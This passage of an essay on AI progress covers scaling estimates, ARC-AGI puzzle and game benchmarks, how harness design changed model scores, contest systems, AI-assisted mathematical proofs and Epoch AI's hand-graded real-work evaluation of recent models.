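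Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations, so 10²⁶ is only about 170 times as much. That increase would lower the loss to about 1.80 by Hoffmann's formula. So small an improvement in prediction seems unlikely to explain the difference between Chinchilla and a model that can rewrite a large program, which gives some support to Kaplan's account. An outside estimate also supports it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a three-year-old result with 1/216 of the computing.

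OpenAI proposed using perplexity to measure how capable models are. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and that developers could easily game it. But he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers presumably need it to find out which of their ideas work, so the contributions of algorithms and computing are hard to separate.

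Much of the progress since 2024 isn't scaling in the strict sense, since developers also changed their methods. But a researcher from 2022 would recognize nearly everything in a current model. Developers were already following pre-training with reinforcement learning before ChatGPT, and have since changed the balance between the two and many of the details. Critics who said in 2022 that larger pre-training runs wouldn't be enough may well have been right, but there is much less evidence that researchers would have to abandon this whole family of methods.

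### Grids and games

The ARC tests are a good way to track this progress because ARC Prize designed them to resist memorization. ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few solved examples, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In one puzzle, the solver sees three pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair contains several gray shapes with holes, and a small key that matches one hole to red, two to blue and three to green. In the second grid, the same shapes are colored according to the key. The solver then gets a new grid with different shapes and a different key, and must fill in every square of the finished version correctly. This requires no knowledge beyond how to count and what a hole is. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles helps less than remembering past questions would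 on a school exam.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody explains what the colors mean, what the actions do or how to win.

One of the games, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player doesn't know that, and has to try an action, see which squares change, and guess what they represent. After learning to move around, the player still has to work out how to deal with a guard, and then predict where a patrol will be several moves later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of the game, choosing a goal, and planning how to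 reach it.

The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize had members of the public try the games, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 of these people. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the median is 40, a system loses credit for taking more than 40 actions. A score of 100 percent means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

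An ordinary person wouldn't score 100 percent. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, and about half of those who finished needed more actions than the median. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

### From 0.51 percent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best score that ARC Prize had verified for a frontier model was 0.51 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common ways in which models failed that spring:

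- They noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule.
- They mistook the game for a different one they knew from their training data.
- They completed a level without learning how the game worked, so their success didn't help them on the next.

All three are failures to build a model of the game, which Lake and colleagues had said pattern recognizers would find difficult. Scores then rose very quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on December 4, which the table shows alongside earlier verified scores. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

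| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The fair comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol uses the standard harness for both. Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol scored 7.8, an eightfold improvement in about two months. People often compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 percent instead, but *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this mixes two different tests.

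Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game. For example, the entry "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player is facing. Other entries listed the moves it planned and their required order. According to ARC Prize, Astra was turning unfamiliar games into small symbolic models of their rules.

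Astra also learned from little experience. With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to the maximum, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected an AI to need far more exploration than a person, even when it could finish a game.

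ARC Prize counts only actions in the game, not the enormous amount of text Astra trained on, so neither result measures learning efficiency in the widest sense.

### One model, several harnesses

The standard harness caused some of the early failures. When OpenAI's researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, they found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and a few short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

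When OpenAI changed these two settings on the same model, its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced only a sixth as much text. Zeng and colleagues got much further with a harness they call Schema, which requires the model to decide what the objects in the game are, write the rules as a computer program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves.

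| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Reasoning preserved, record condensed | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues replayed any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. But a second try can't explain most of the 82-point difference.

These results support the assembly view's claim that organization matters. Minsky said that the same agents with different connections might build nothing, and here the same model weights scored 13 percent with the standard harness and 95 percent with different software around them. The model evidently had abilities that the standard harness didn't bring out.

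The results are much weaker evidence about whether *narrow* parts can add up to something general. A harness would score zero on the games without the language model, which has to decide what a colored square represents. The better harnesses mostly add memory and a good procedure, which a broad system needs as much as a collection of specialists does.

Some harnesses rely more on their designers' intelligence than others. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game with a harness handmade for it, but 0 on an unfamiliar game. Voss's objection to narrow AI fits this case well because the designers had worked out part of the solution themselves. It applies less to Schema, whose instructions would make sense in almost any game.

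According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He also admits that different companies' settings make their models harder to compare.

Astra's scores depended more on how the harness handled memory than on how long the model reasoned. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard harness, and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent when the harness preserved the reasoning. The 96.7 percent score came from a run with reasoning effort set to "none". Long reasoning probably helps most when a model has to rebuild its understanding at every move. That doesn't fully explain the results, though, because with the standard harness Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with a low level.

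A harness can also become unnecessary. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to become part of the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as an instruction users typed. Astra already seems to do some of what weaker models are instructed to do in Schema. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own notation, although its instructions in the standard harness were only to choose its notes.

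Astra went further when it had tools for writing and running programs. In tu93 it began with a program for finding its way through the maze, and later wrote one for combat, one that predicted the patrols, and one that checked its predictions against the screen. This is close to the process Drexler imagined, in which a system meets a new task and builds a specialist for it, although here it took place within a single game and Astra did all the building. It is the clearest example so far both of narrow systems extending what a machine can do and of their dependence on a broad system to decide which specialists are needed.

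### Systems built for the contest

ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems that must work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a puzzle. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25 percent, and that four teams passed the 85 percent target. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower with the standard harness, but the conditions were different.

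It would be easy to conclude that narrow systems have matched the general ones. But many of the contest systems have a general model inside. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. It runs on an open language model from the Qwen family with 176 billion parameters, and works differently on the two tests:

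- For a puzzle, several agents each write programs that turn the example inputs into the example outputs. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers.
- For a game, each agent tests a guess with a few actions at a time. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any program it may want to use again.

The system doesn't change the model's weights during a game, so everything it learns there goes into its files and its current input. To fit the model onto the contest's hardware, the developers removed some of its experts and stored the rest at lower numerical precision, which made the general model more specialized. Frieder attributes the scores to many design choices working together, none responsible for most of the success.

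Other systems are entirely narrow. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only ARC puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the network scored 44 percent on the public version of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

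Vakde's network did far better on ARC puzzles than GPT-4o, which scored 5 percent, but nobody would call it the more general system, because it can't read a sentence. An ARC score therefore can't establish by itself that a system is general, even though every puzzle in the test is new to it. Vakde says the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles need. The rules in the test are new, but people chose the kind of rule, and a designer who knows that kind can build a system for it.

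In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network. It searches for programs that explain a puzzle's examples, favoring shorter ones. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Case and Danger then combined it with the neural system that won the ARC-AGI-2 contest in 2025. The combination scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, which they report is better than either system alone. The two systems use quite different methods, but both were built for the same kind of puzzle, so combining them improved accuracy without widening the range of tasks they could do.

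A frontier model's score means more than a contest system's because the same weights can also draft a contract or repair a program. But its developers could have trained it on similar games once ARC-AGI-3 became well known. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

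### Mathematics without an answer key

By the middle of 2026, AI models were solving problems that no person had solved. OpenAI's researchers found GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent puzzling partly because the same model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture concerns any network of points and links that stays connected when any one link is removed, and says that you can choose a set of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. In May, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

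Larger results followed in the autumn. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents found, Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859.

This is better evidence of reasoning than an ordinary test score, because the models had no known answers to memorize. They also couldn't have tried every possibility. If a proof took 500 steps, with only two plausible choices at each, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ ways to proceed. Even a system that can make millions of attempts has to choose well which directions to pursue.

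According to Faisal, ARC Prize thinks the mathematical work and the ARC-AGI-3 games draw on the same abilities, namely finding a goal, planning, memory and exploration. If so, a model that does well at one should do well at the other. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in July seemed to contradict this, but much of the contradiction disappeared when the harness let the model retain its own reasoning.

Mathematics is still an unusually favorable subject because programs can often check proofs, so developers can give a model an enormous amount of reliably scored practice. People also chose these problems, and in Alpöge's case a mathematician took part in the work. The proofs show that current methods can produce deep reasoning where success is easy to recognize, but not how well the same models reason when answers can't be checked automatically.

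### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models some of its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of the models met that standard on any of the tasks. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

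A model can average 82 percent without producing a single acceptable result because work often has to be good in every part. A report with accurate figures and sound calculations is still poor if it leaves out the main finding. Epoch noticed that in research tasks, the models had trouble picking out what was important, tended to reuse existing ideas, and relied on their first attempts.

The last of these is surprising, because models will revise a proof or a program hundreds of times. But a failed test shows that a program is wrong, while no similar test shows that the first draft of an analysis is dull, so the model has to detect that itself. It may fail to, since Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. For the same reason, adding a second copy of the model as a checker would probably help less here than in programming.

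GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on unfamiliar games and 65 percent on Epoch's tasks. This may be partly because players can see when they have won a game, while researchers have to decide what counts as a good answer. A better harness might help somewhat, as it did in the games. For example, it could have the model write three versions of an answer and compare them, but the comparison would still depend on the model's judgment.

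Epoch hires skilled researchers, and most adults would also fail to meet its standard, so its result does not show that the models are below human level in general. In one kind of task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects from a contractor. The test also covers only one employer's work. It is more useful as evidence of where the models fall short, which is in picking out what matters from a lot of information. Office managers and social workers also have to do this.

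### What researchers expected

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey on the future of the field. Of its 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Skeptics of large language models often cited the figure afterward.

The question was ambiguous, and whether respondents were right depends on how they read it. If they had larger pre-training runs in mind, Kaplan's account suggests that they were right to expect developers to need something more. Developers then found some of what they needed within the same family of methods, much sooner than many people had expected. If respondents meant that neural networks trained by prediction and reinforcement learning would soon stop improving, their prediction has not held so far. The best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24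 to 91 percent in a year.

Even close observers of the field underestimated particular abilities. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) said that AGI still required new ideas, but expected reasoning to improve in 2026 through "refinement loops", in which a system proposes an answer, checks it and tries again. That prediction turned out well, and Frieder's agents work in much this way. But ARC Prize's prediction that AI would need more exploration than people in its new games held only from March to September.

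Skeptics' forecasts have held up better for abilities that developers haven't found a way to score. Language models can now solve unfamiliar puzzles, which many people said they would never do, and success on those puzzles is clearly measurable. Learning a job over several months still has no measure comparable to a finished grid or a completed level, and GPT-6.2 Astra's weights don't change over a hundred games.
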